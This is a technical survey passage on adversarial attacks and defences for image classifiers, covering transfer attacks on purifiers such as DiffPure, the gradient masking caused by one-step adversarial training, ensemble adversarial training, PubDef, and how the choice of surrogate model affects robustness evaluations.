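Attacks computed on a surrogate without the filter can still expose the weakness. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested plain PGD and 23 transfer attacks with an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16 levels. Plain PGD made a system with the guided denoiser fail on 84.5% of images. DI, an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation, raised this to 98.9%. The original "white-box" test had left 69.2% accuracy at the same nominal budget, but its attacks took only one or four steps, compared with 50 for DI. The original test was therefore weak even as a transfer test, although differences in the classifiers and images may account for part of the gap.

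Their most surprising result concerned DiffPure, a defence built on a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure adds random noise to the input to mask the attacker's changes, then uses the model to remove the noise. Zhao and colleagues report that its developers claimed it was more robust to white-box attacks than adversarial training.

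DiffPure misclassified 8.3% of the images without an attack. Plain PGD on ResNet-50 raised the error rate only to 13.1%, and most of the transfer attacks left it below 30%. But an attack that used a trained network to generate its perturbations raised it to 62.0%, and one with an adversarially trained surrogate raised it to 69.4%. Even if every original error remained an error under that last attack, the attack fooled about two-thirds of the images that DiffPure had classified correctly, so DiffPure's white-box vulnerability at this budget is at least that high.

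Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to DiffPure's random noise, which varies sharply from pixel to pixel, so the defence removes fine-grained changes well but leaves broad, smooth patterns in place. NRP, another cleaning network in their study, was trained on smooth patterns and showed the opposite weakness. The generated perturbations fooled DiffPure on 62.0% of images but NRP on only 3.9%, while plain PGD fooled NRP on 78.9%. A tester who tried only PGD would have ranked the two defences in the wrong order for an attacker with a trained generator.

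The bound for DiffPure does not apply to smaller budgets, where a smooth pattern may be too faint to change the label. But a later study used a surrogate with its own filter and found that DiffPure was also vulnerable at a budget of 4 levels.

### A surrogate with its own filter

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attack built through one input-cleaning filter, or purifier, would work against others. Every system in this experiment had the form f(g(x)), where g is a purifier and f is the same ordinary ResNet-50, so only g changed between surrogate and target.

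The eight target purifiers were a mean filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood; a filter that adds Gaussian noise and then blurs; strong JPEG compression; and five diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure. The surrogate's purifier was DDIM, a fast diffusion method that here removed the noise in three steps. Full diffusion purifiers take many more steps, and computing gradients through all of them can exhaust memory. With three steps, PGD could use gradients through both the purifier and the classifier. Because DDIM adds random noise, the attack averaged the loss over five random runs at each of its 40 steps. The researchers then submitted the images to the other systems without changing them or querying those systems first.

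The table gives the share of images misclassified at ε = 4/255, for three ways of building the attack.

| Target purifier | PGD on the bare classifier | Attack through the mean filter | Attack through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 100.0% (direct attack) | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8% | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
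| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

The paper's headline average transfer success of 80.4% includes the undefended classifier as a ninth target. The average over the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%, compared with 16.5% for PGD on the bare classifier. A tester who left the purifier out of the surrogate would have concluded that DiffPure stopped nearly every attack, even though it fails on most images when the surrogate includes DDIM.

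Some of these failures may not be due to the attack. Wang and colleagues say they chose images that every system classified correctly beforehand, but they also list accuracies of 87.0% to 97.8% for the purified systems without an attack. If both statements are about the same images, the success rates include errors that the purifiers caused on their own. These errors would account for at most 7.3 percentage points of the 79.5% average, so the main result would still hold.

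Which purifier the surrogate used mattered as much as whether it had one. The attack through the mean filter used the same optimisation as the one through DDIM, and it worked on the similar blurring filter but hardly at all on most diffusion purifiers. Wang and colleagues explain this by mapping which pixels of each purifier's output still respond to small changes in the input. A strong purifier leaves fewer responsive pixels, and these tend to overlap with those of other purifiers. An attack that survives a strong purifier usually survives a weak one, but an attack built through a weak filter can rely on changes that a stronger one erases. The maps fit the transfer results but do not prove that the overlap causes the transfer.

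The attacker also needs an accurate gradient through the purifier. In another test, the researchers ran DDIM normally but calculated the gradient as if DDIM had left the image unchanged. Attacks using this shortcut succeeded 54.2% of the time against JPEG but only 15.8% against DiffPure. Diffusion purifiers considerably alter even unattacked images, so the shortcut makes the gradient inaccurate.

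### What the shared classifier limits

In the purifier experiment, the attacker had the exact weights of the ResNet-50 behind every target but did not know the purifier, so access to the complete system was grey-box. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared classifier did not make success inevitable, since the attack through the mean filter shared it too and still failed against DiffPure. This shows that sharing the classifier is not enough for transfer, but every purifier test used the same ResNet-50, so the experiment leaves open whether attacks would transfer without it. In separate tests on bare classifiers, PGD from ResNet-50 fooled networks of other designs only 2.8% of the time at this budget. The 80.4% figure is therefore little evidence of how well an attacker would do without knowing either the purifier or the classifier, although Wang and colleagues warn that public purifiers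 could expose private systems.

Crafting the attack on the same classifier that the defence uses does not weaken the lower bound on white-box vulnerability, because a white-box attacker also has the classifier's weights. DiffPure with this ResNet-50 therefore fails on at least 63.6% of the test images under white-box attack at ε = 4/255, although some of these errors may occur without an attack, and the figure is subject to chance variation from DiffPure's noise.

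Transfer can be compared with a direct attack only for the two simple filters, mean and Gaussian. Direct attacks on these succeeded on every image, while transfer through DDIM failed on 5.8% and 3.8% of images, respectively. Wang and colleagues report no direct attack on the diffusion purifiers, but the 63.6% transfer success rate against DiffPure was not the most an attacker could achieve. They raised it to 67.4% by averaging over ten random runs instead of five, which took about nine times the computing time per image.

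## Defences trained on attacks from other models

Unlike the filters in the previous section, some defences retrain the classifier on attacked images. The result depends on which model the trainer used to build those images. If the trainer builds them on the network being trained, using an attack that takes little compute, the network can learn to make that attack produce weak images instead of learning to classify strong ones correctly. Training on images built on other networks can produce a classifier that resists transfer attacks but still fails against direct ones.

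### One-step adversarial training

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every training step needs many gradient computations. Before the 2017 competition, Kurakin and co-authors therefore trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with a one-step attack called Step-LL. It computes one gradient and changes every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the score of the lowest-scoring label. The trained network resisted one-step attacks but not multi-step attacks. Multi-step attacks had transferred poorly between models, so the researchers concluded that the network should still resist attackers who couldn't see its weights.

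Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that this conclusion was wrong. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16 brightness levels out of 256. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | One-step-trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, direct | 69.6% | 26.6% |
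| One step, transfer from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps, direct | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random move, then one step, direct | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The direct one-step attack raised the trained network's error rate by 4.6 percentage points over its rate with no attack. The same attack computed on Inception v4, which had no defence, raised it by 14.3 points. Attacks from three other surrogates produced error rates between 35.2% and 35.9%. Transfer attacks could also cause more errors than the direct attack on a larger network, Inception-ResNet v2, after one-step training. Its error rate was 21.4% under the direct attack and up to 31.0% under transfer.

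### How training masked the gradients

Adversarial training is supposed to lower the loss at the worst permitted version of each image. One-step training puts the output of the one-step attack in its place:

min over θ of the average of L(θ, x₁(θ), y), where x₁(θ) = x − ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL) )

Here y_LL is the label with the lowest score. The attacked image x₁ depends on the weights θ, because the attack uses the network's own gradient. Training can therefore lower this loss by removing the images near x that fool the network, or by changing the gradient at x so that the attack no longer finds them. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

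A small change in the loss can cause this. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by up to 10 levels, and brightening it by 10 fools the network but darkening it never does. If the loss dips slightly over the first level of brightening before it climbs, the gradient at the original image points towards darkening. The one-step attack darkens the pixel by 10 levels and fails. The network is still vulnerable, and an attacker who first brightened the pixel by 5 levels would find a gradient pointing towards further brightening.

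Tramèr and colleagues found signs of this in the real network. On the ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached, but only 7% on the trained network. The similarity between the directions of the one-step and multi-step perturbations, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average size of the gradients grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss wasn't flat near the images. It was sharply curved, which made the gradient at the image a poor guide to the loss further away.

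One-step perturbations built on the adversarially trained Inception v3 were also weaker against other networks. They made Inception v4 fail on 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for those built on the ordinary Inception v3. If the network had only learned to resist strong perturbations, those built on it should still have been strong against a network without that training.

This is a form of gradient masking, like the rounding in JPEG compression and the vanishing gradients in PixelDefend.

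The researchers got around the curved region with a small change to the attack:

1. Move every pixel up or down at random by α, which they set to half of ε.
2. Compute the gradient at this new point.
3. Move every pixel by the remaining ε − α in the direction that the gradient gives.

This still takes only one gradient computation, but it raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. It also did better than two gradient steps from the original image, so on this network a random first step was more useful than one that followed the gradient. PGD's random starting point helps avoid the same problem.

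### When transfer beats a direct attack

The target's vulnerability R is at least the transfer success rate. If a direct attack on the same images, with the same budget, succeeds less often, then

R ≥ R̂(transfer) > R̂(direct)

and the direct attack has missed fooling images that exist. The tester should treat its low success rate as a fault in the attack and not as evidence of robustness. For the one-step-trained Inception v3, the direct attack understated the error rate by at least 36.3 − 26.6 = 9.7 points, while sampling error on 10,000 images is only about one point. The attack with the random move puts the shortfall at 38.2 points or more, so the check exposed the failure but greatly understated its size.

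Passing the check proves much less than failing it. On the ordinary Inception v3, the direct one-step attack caused an error rate of 69.6%, while the strongest of 20 transfer attacks caused 51.2%. The direct attack would therefore have passed the check, but a second gradient step raised the error rate to 86.3%.

Carlini and colleagues recommend this check for evaluations of defences. The choice of surrogate matters because a weak transfer attack won't expose a broken direct attack. They advise starting with a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to an existing network, the network without those layers is a good choice. They also suggest using a strong adversarially trained surrogate, attacking several surrogates at once, and building images that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence.

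A surrogate that shares the defence may share its masked gradients. Against the one-step-trained Inception-ResNet, attacks from the one-step-trained Inception v3 caused 25.7% errors, compared with 30.3% to 31.0% for attacks from three ordinary networks. A tester who used only the one-step-trained surrogate would have found an error rate 4.3 points above that of the direct attack, instead of 9.6 points with the strongest ordinary surrogate. The undefended classifier is therefore a sensible surrogate for this check, even though attacks built on it were a poor substitute for directly attacking the guided denoiser.

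Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the transfer and direct attacks image by image. When only the transfer attack succeeds on some images, the tester should look for what those images have in common and find out why the direct attack failed on them.

They recommend several related checks. A multi-step attack should do better than a single-step one. A larger budget should never lower the success rate, and an unlimited budget should raise it to 100%. A gradient attack should also do better than random noise or a search that uses only the target's outputs. Testing only with the attack used in training is especially risky, because the network may have adapted to that attack alone.

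### Ensemble adversarial training

One-step training went wrong because the network's own weights determined how strong its training attacks were. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the attacks from other networks, whose weights stay fixed. They replaced half the images in each batch with one-step adversarial examples, built either on the network in training or on one of two or three ordinary networks trained beforehand. Changes in the network's own gradients cannot weaken the examples built on the fixed networks.

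They tested the result with 20 transfer attacks, using five attack algorithms and three surrogates held out of training. The table again gives error rates.

| Network and training | No attack | One-step direct attack | Strongest of 20 transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
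| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Transfer attacks became less effective, and the gradients became more informative. On the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, the one-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the multi-step loss, up from 7%. But Tramèr and colleagues report that stronger direct attacks (multi-step attacks and the attack with a random move) still caused about as many errors as on the one-step-trained network, where the rates were around 60%. The version with three fixed networks even passed the transfer check, because the direct one-step attack caused more errors (43.3%) than the transfer attack (33.4%).

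The researchers argued that an attacker without the weights can use these stronger direct attacks only if they transfer, and at the time they transferred poorly. Their ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet came first among 70 entries in the opening round of the 2017 competition. They then released the model, so other teams could attack it directly, and most of the final entries built on it. The guided denoiser won the final on average accuracy but fell to 11.8% under the worst attacks. An entry that randomly perturbed images before passing them to the ensemble-trained network kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack, including some built on the released weights.

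Wu and co-authors then developed a stronger transfer attack, which makes more use of gradients that flow through a residual network's skip connections, the shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers. In an April 2020 addition to their paper, Tramèr and colleagues report that this attack cut the accuracy of their most robust network to 22%, with a budget of 16 levels out of 255. The strongest transfer attack in their original test had left it at 73.0%. If the two test sets are comparable, the lower bound on the same network's vulnerability rose from about 9% to about 72% of the images it classified correctly before the attack.

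Tramèr and colleagues had offered a theoretical guarantee that limits their method's error under a future transfer attack, provided that attack is not "much stronger" on average than the ones used in training. A defender can't check that condition for attacks that don't exist yet, and the 2020 attack was much stronger than the earlier ones.

Multi-step adversarial training has since become practical on ImageNet and has superseded ensemble training. One-step attacks can still be useful in training, although they don't always produce robust networks. When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the one-step attack with a random move, the network kept over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD. In 2020 Wong and co-authors used a similar attack but tuned the step sizes and stopped training early. Their networks were about as robust to direct attack as networks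 trained on multi-step attacks.

### PubDef

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) claim robustness only to transfer attacks from public models. They assume an attacker who can download any public model for the task and run any known attack on it, but who cannot train a network or send the target the many queries that a query-based attack needs. The attacker also does not know the target's weights or training data.

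They describe the situation as a game. The attacker chooses a pair consisting of a surrogate and an attack algorithm, and the defender chooses a network. In a simple version with four surrogates and PGD as the only algorithm, the defender trains four networks, one against each surrogate, and picks among them at random. If both sides choose as well as they can, average accuracy is 73.0%. Training one network against all four attacks does much better, with accuracies from 90.4% to 96.3%. The training objective for that single network is

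min over θ of the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ, y) ]

where xᵢ is the attacked image from pair i and πᵢ is the probability that the attacker chooses that pair. The attacked images don't depend on θ, so training can't weaken them, and the trainer can compute them once in advance. But nothing in the objective involves an attack on the network itself, so training gives it no direct incentive to resist one.

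No efficient method is known for solving this larger game exactly, so Sitawarin and colleagues use simple rules. They sort public models into four groups by training method: normal training, adversarial training under a per-pixel budget, adversarial training under a straight-line distance budget, and training for robustness to ordinary image corruption such as noise. They take one surrogate from each group and run PGD on it. If another model in the group is a stronger surrogate against the trained network, they swap it in. For ImageNet they used three groups, because public models trained under the straight-line budget were hard to find.

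Covering each group mattered more than using many surrogates. On CIFAR-10, a defence trained on attacks from all four groups had 88.6% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack. Accuracy fell to 56.9% without the corruption-trained surrogate and to 60.1% without the surrogate trained under the straight-line budget. Training on attacks from all 24 public models added only about one point.

The test combined those 24 models with 11 attack algorithms, for 264 transfer attacks. The table gives each network's accuracy under the single attack that lowered it most. This can be higher than its accuracy when an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. The last column is for Square, a direct attack that tries random changes and uses the target's scores to decide which to keep.

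| Data and defence | No attack | Strongest transfer attack | Square, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 96.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, best adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10, PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 8.8% |
| ImageNet, none | 80.4% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| ImageNet, best adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% | 57.6% |
| ImageNet, PubDef | 78.5% | 62.3% | 32.3% |

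"Best adversarial training" here means the most robust network on RobustBench with the same architecture as PubDef. Part of the ImageNet gap may come from the choice of surrogates. The ImageNet baseline is a ResNet-50 by Salman and co-authors, and the 24 surrogates include a ResNet-50 by the same team. If they are the same network, and the researchers didn't leave it out when testing the baseline, the 36.2% may reflect a direct attack. On CIFAR-10, where the baseline isn't among the surrogates, PubDef still leads by 19.8 points.

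When Sitawarin and colleagues ran PGD with enough steps on PubDef's own weights, accuracy fell to 0%, so white-box vulnerability on the tested images was 100%. They report this as a single figure and do not name the dataset. Geometry helps explain how a network can do so well against transfer attacks and so badly against direct ones. For any one CIFAR-10 image, the 264 attacks produce at most 264 altered versions, which span at most 264 of the image's 3,072 dimensions, while PGD on the target can search all 3,072.

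This result is compatible with the claim that PubDef keeps 62.3% accuracy under the strongest of 264 transfer attacks. Carlini and colleagues argue that critics should judge a defence under the conditions its designers state, and by that rule the 0% doesn't refute PubDef. It does mean that the 62% and 36% figures don't show which of the two networks is more vulnerable. Under the query attack, the adversarially trained network does better on both datasets.

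### Whether full access is a realistic assumption

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that few attackers have the powers that the white-box setting assumes. A strong direct attack requires the weights, skill in machine learning and knowledge of the application. An operator can keep the weights secret, return only the top label, limit queries and watch for suspicious patterns. In authentication or malware detection, one failed attempt may expose the attacker. Running a known attack on a downloaded model is far easier, and the operator's measures don't prevent it.

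Defending a model against attackers with full access also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 63.0%, while PubDef lowered it by about two points. An operator who won't accept the larger loss may deploy no defence.

A rough calculation with these figures favours PubDef. Suppose a share q of all images comes from attackers with full access, nobody attacks the rest, and every error costs the same. If direct attacks reduce PubDef to 0% on ImageNet, its overall accuracy is 78.5% × (1 − q). The adversarially trained network's overall accuracy is at most 63.0% × (1 − q) + 36.2% × q, because its accuracy under transfer attacks is an upper limit on its accuracy under the best direct attack. The adversarially trained network can be more accurate overall only if q is above about 30%, which would be an extraordinary share of traffic.

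That threshold assumes that a successful attack does as much damage as an ordinary mistake. If it does 100 times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. An attacker who has obtained the weights can send as many images as the system accepts, so q may rise sharply after a leak.

Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can recover the weights of a model that runs on users' devices, citing research on Google's phishing filter and Tesla's Autopilot. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may depend on a secret, but only if the operator can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it through queries. PubDef's weights only partly meet these conditions. An operator can train a new network after a leak, but attackers can then use the leaked network, which has the same defence, as a surrogate for the new one. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a separately trained copy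 with the same defence was a much better surrogate than an ordinary copy. Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacks from one ensemble-trained Inception v3 did not work on another, though they tested this before transfer attacks improved.

An attacker may not need a leak, because Sitawarin and colleagues have published their code and someone with suitable data could train a PubDef network to use as a surrogate. None of the 264 attacks used such a surrogate. A new kind of model published after the defender has finished training could also produce stronger attacks. When the researchers left a group of surrogates out of training, the strongest attack always came from that group. The 11 algorithms also don't include the skip-connection attack that was so effective against ensemble adversarial training.

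Query attacks need neither the weights nor a surrogate. On CIFAR-10, 100 queries per image reduced PubDef's accuracy to 55.2% and 1,000 reduced it to 8.8%. Query limits help only if they are strict enough and the attacker can't spread the queries over many accounts.

Assuming full access is also useful when no attacker has it. Carlini and colleagues point out that some testers want to know the worst a system can do under conditions nobody planned for. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A direct search is much more likely to find it. PubDef's good results against transfer attacks give little information about whether such a failure exists.

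Sitawarin and colleagues concede most of the security objections, saying that PubDef suits only systems whose weights stay secret and that a determined, well-funded attacker could probably train a private surrogate and get past it. They aim to stop the attacks that take the least effort while losing almost no ordinary accuracy, and to leave the rest to other safeguards. For query attacks, they combined PubDef with an existing defence that adds random noise to each input. This raised PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries from the Square attack from 8.8% to 79.8%, compared with 78.9% for the adversarially trained network with the same noise. Accuracy on unattacked images was 88.9% for PubDef and 85.0% for the other network.

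The noise result needs the same caution as the one-step results, because Carlini and colleagues warn that randomised models often defeat searches that use only the model's outputs. Noise obscures which of Square's changes helped, but images that fool the model may still exist. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the 79.8% accuracy using the evaluation procedure of the noise defence's designers, and a query attack adapted to the noise could lower it.

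## Image classifiers with different architectures and different robustness

For PubDef, Sitawarin and colleagues grouped public models by training method rather than by architecture, the arrangement of a network's layers. A tester who knows that a target is a ResNet-50 can't always attack an open ResNet-50 and treat the result as close to that of a direct attack. Recent experiments show that this fails when only one of the two networks has gone through adversarial training.

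### Convolutional networks and transformers

Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters over the picture and builds larger patterns layer by layer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and passes information between every pair of them. In 2021 Mahmood and co-authors found that attacks transferred poorly between the two types. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) report in *RobustBlack* that Mahmood's team also suggested combining several models, which could improve robustness when attackers can't access the gradients.

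The condition about gradients is important. Weak transfer shows that images built to fool the convolutional network alone seldom fool the transformer, but other images may fool both. An attacker with both sets of weights can search for those directly by solving

max over permitted δ of [ L₁(x + δ, y) + L₂(x + δ, y) ]

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the two networks. Liu and colleagues had already built images against four networks at once in 2016. Low transfer between the parts of a combined system therefore puts no upper limit on the vulnerability of the whole.

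Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, give newer figures for both types. They assembled ordinary and adversarially trained (robust) versions of 36 architectures. Testing every pair was impractical, so they used small versions of four architectures as surrogates (three convolutional and one transformer) and eight larger networks as targets (seven convolutional and one transformer). Their attack, MIG, averages gradients over 20 copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, and adds momentum. The perturbation budget was 16 levels out of 255.

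The table gives the accuracy that the targets kept on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, averaged over the individual pairs. Lower figures mean stronger transfer.

| Surrogate | Ordinary convolutional targets | Ordinary transformer target | Robust convolutional targets | Robust transformer target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.5% | 83.8% | 63.8% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary convolutional | 27.3% | 52.4% | 46.7% | 54.9% |
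| Ordinary transformer | 41.1% | 33.9% | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| Robust convolutional | 22.2% | 34.7% | 9.0% | 19.3% |
| Robust transformer | 34.3% | 39.5% | 23.8% | 6.9% |

When the surrogate and target were both ordinary or both robust, attacks transferred better within an architecture type than across types. But attacks made on the robust transformer transferred to robust convolutional networks much better than attacks made on ordinary convolutional networks did. Training therefore made more difference than architecture. The transformer figures are less certain because each comes from only one surrogate or one target.

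These results also complicate a proposal by Hwang and co-authors (2024) to measure how similar two architectures are by their transfer rates. Attacks made on an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced a robust DenseNet201's accuracy to 46.6%, while attacks made on a robust transformer reduced it to 25.1%. By this measure, the transformer would be more similar to DenseNet201 than DenseNet121 is, even though DenseNet121 is a smaller version of the same architecture. Transfer rates can only measure architectural similarity if the networks have had the same kind of training.

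### Two networks with the same architecture

Wang and colleagues, who ran the experiment with DDIM and other purifiers, also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one. They used a budget of 4 levels and 500 photographs that all the networks in the comparison classified correctly before the attack. PGD on the ordinary network fooled it on every photograph but fooled the robust one on only two (0.4%). PGD on the robust network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%. Six attacks designed for transfer did little better, reaching at most 2.2% from ordinary to robust and 6.4% from robust to ordinary.

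Direct PGD fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 32.2% of the images. Attacks crafted on robust networks with other architectures also fooled it more often than attacks crafted on the ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives PGD's success rates among four robust networks. ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network, while ViT-B and Swin-B are transformers.

| Robust surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
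|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% (direct) | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% (direct) | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% (direct) | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% (direct) |

The transfer rate between different robust networks averaged 5.8%, compared with 2.8% from the ordinary ResNet-50 to ordinary networks of the other three designs. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to robust networks being sensitive to the same parts of a picture. Even so, a tester who attacked the robust ResNet-50 through any of the other robust networks would have found less than a quarter of the failures that direct PGD found.

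In another comparison, Djilani and colleagues used an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate and robust versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2 as targets. AutoAttack, a direct attack, succeeded most often on ResNet-18 (50.5%), then ResNet-50 (43.8%) and WideResNet-50-2 (42.9%). All nine transfer attacks instead succeeded most often on ResNet-50, then WideResNet-50-2 and then ResNet-18. With LGV, one of the stronger transfer attacks, the rates were 2.9%, 2.6% and 2.3%, respectively.

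Sharing the surrogate's architecture therefore did not make the WideResNet the easiest target. The network most vulnerable to direct attack looked the safest in the transfer results. Those results differ by only a few tenths of a point, so they are weak evidence about these three networks, but a tester who ranked networks by transfer would have had no other evidence. Square, which uses the target's scores, ranked the three in the same order as AutoAttack.

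### Normalised transfer success

A low transfer rate can mean that the surrogate is unlike the target, or that the target resists most attacks. Wang and colleagues separate these two explanations by dividing the transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack when run directly on the target:

normalised transfer success = transfer success rate / direct success rate on the target

For example, PGD on the robust Swin-B fooled the robust ViT-B on 13.6% of images, while PGD on ViT-B itself succeeded on 42.0%. The normalised figure is 13.6/42.0, or about 32%.

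Dividing the transfer rate by the direct PGD success rate on the target can separate pairs with similar raw transfer rates. Transfer from the robust ResNet-50 to the ordinary one succeeded on 5.6% of images, and transfer from the robust ViT-B to the robust Swin-B succeeded on 5.4%. Direct PGD succeeded on every image against the ordinary ResNet-50 but on only 32.4% against the robust Swin-B, so the normalised rates are 5.6% and about 17%. The normalised rate from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the robust one is 0.4/32.2, or about 1%.

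The ratio depends heavily on which direct attack supplies the denominator. With OPS, one of the attacks designed for transfer, images crafted against Swin-B fooled ViT-B on 13.8% of photographs, almost the same rate as with PGD. But OPS run directly on ViT-B succeeded only 17.4% of the time, so the normalised figure rises to 79%. The increase comes from OPS being a poor direct attack on ViT-B, not from greater similarity between the networks. Dividing OPS's transfer rate by PGD's direct rate gives 33% again.

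If the direct attack is broken, the ratio can exceed 100%. This happened with the one-step-trained Inception v3, where transfer attacks caused more errors than the direct one-step attack. Testers should therefore use the strongest available direct attack for the denominator.

Even then, the ratio is mainly useful for comparing surrogates, because a tester who can calculate it already has the direct attack's bound, which is usually higher. The ratio is not itself a bound on vulnerability. It also doesn't give the share of the target's weak images that the transfer attack found, because the two attacks may succeed on different images.

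### Matching the surrogate's robustness to the target's

Djilani and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by keeping the surrogate's architecture fixed for most of their attacks. They ran each of those attacks once with an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate and once with a robust version. On average, robust surrogates lowered success by 35.2 percentage points against an ordinary ResNet-50 and raised it by 6.4 points against robust targets. These averages include two hybrid attacks, BASES and TREMBA, which query the target and use groups of surrogates, so the averages don't measure transfer alone.

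The choice of surrogate can greatly affect the success of GHOST, a pure transfer attack that randomly alters the surrogate's connections while it runs. Against Swin-L, the most robust network in the study, GHOST's success rate rose from 0.53% with the ordinary surrogate to 8.16% with the robust one. AutoAttack succeeded on 26.0% of images, so GHOST's rate rose from about 2% of AutoAttack's to about 31%. The ordinary surrogate would have given a tester a valid but almost useless lower bound on Swin-L's vulnerability.

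Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in a much larger test. They ran nine attacks against 78 CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of 8 levels, and 85 ImageNet networks, with a budget of 4 levels. Some networks were undefended and the others had a published defence. For each dataset, they ranked the defended networks by accuracy under direct AutoAttack and used the lowest, median and highest as surrogates. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the error rate on average.

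| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Least robust defended | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Median defended | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Most robust defended | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

Previous benchmarks had mostly used undefended surrogates. On the defended CIFAR-10 networks, the strongest attack from an undefended surrogate raised error by 4.6 percentage points, while the strongest from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2. Undefended surrogates therefore gave a valid lower bound on white-box vulnerability, but it was almost four times smaller than the bound from defended surrogates.

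The same table suggests that a defended surrogate's degree of robustness matters much less. To test this separately, Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their robustness to AutoAttack, divided the list into ten equal groups and picked one network at random from each. They then used each of the ten as a surrogate to attack the other defended networks. The correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its transfer success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, and they concluded that robustness was not a significant factor.

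That conclusion does not contradict *RobustBlack*, which compared robust surrogates with ordinary ones. Fenaux and colleagues also found a large difference between those two groups. They used their ranking test to check whether, among surrogates that already have a defence, the most robust one is the best choice. Ten surrogates are too few to settle that question, because a measured correlation of 0.5 in a sample that small is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. The test shows that a high rank on a robustness leaderboard is not enough reason to choose a surrogate, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

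LGV is an exception that helps explain the pattern. On CIFAR-10, LGV with the most robust defended surrogate added 89.5 points of error on undefended targets but only 3.8 on defended ones, much as an ordinary surrogate would. Before attacking, LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and without adversarial images, which both teams suspect removes some of its robustness.

When a target combines models, an attack can also succeed because its surrogate matches one of them. The network that ranked second under AutoAttack in Djilani and colleagues' study mixes the outputs of a robust model and an ordinary one. Several attacks built on ordinary surrogates succeeded more often on this mixture than on older networks with plain adversarial training, even though the older networks were much weaker under AutoAttack. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary component causes this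 vulnerability.

### Large budgets and image damage

The studies' disagreement about how well robust surrogates work against ordinary targets is harder to resolve. Awad and colleagues found that robust surrogates were slightly better than ordinary ones even against these targets, while Djilani and colleagues and Fenaux and colleagues found that they were much worse. Awad and colleagues used a budget of 16 levels, while the other two teams' main ImageNet tests used 4. Awad and colleagues' robust networks were also less robust than many of those in the other studies, because they had been trained only against changes of up to 2 levels. No experiment varied these conditions separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

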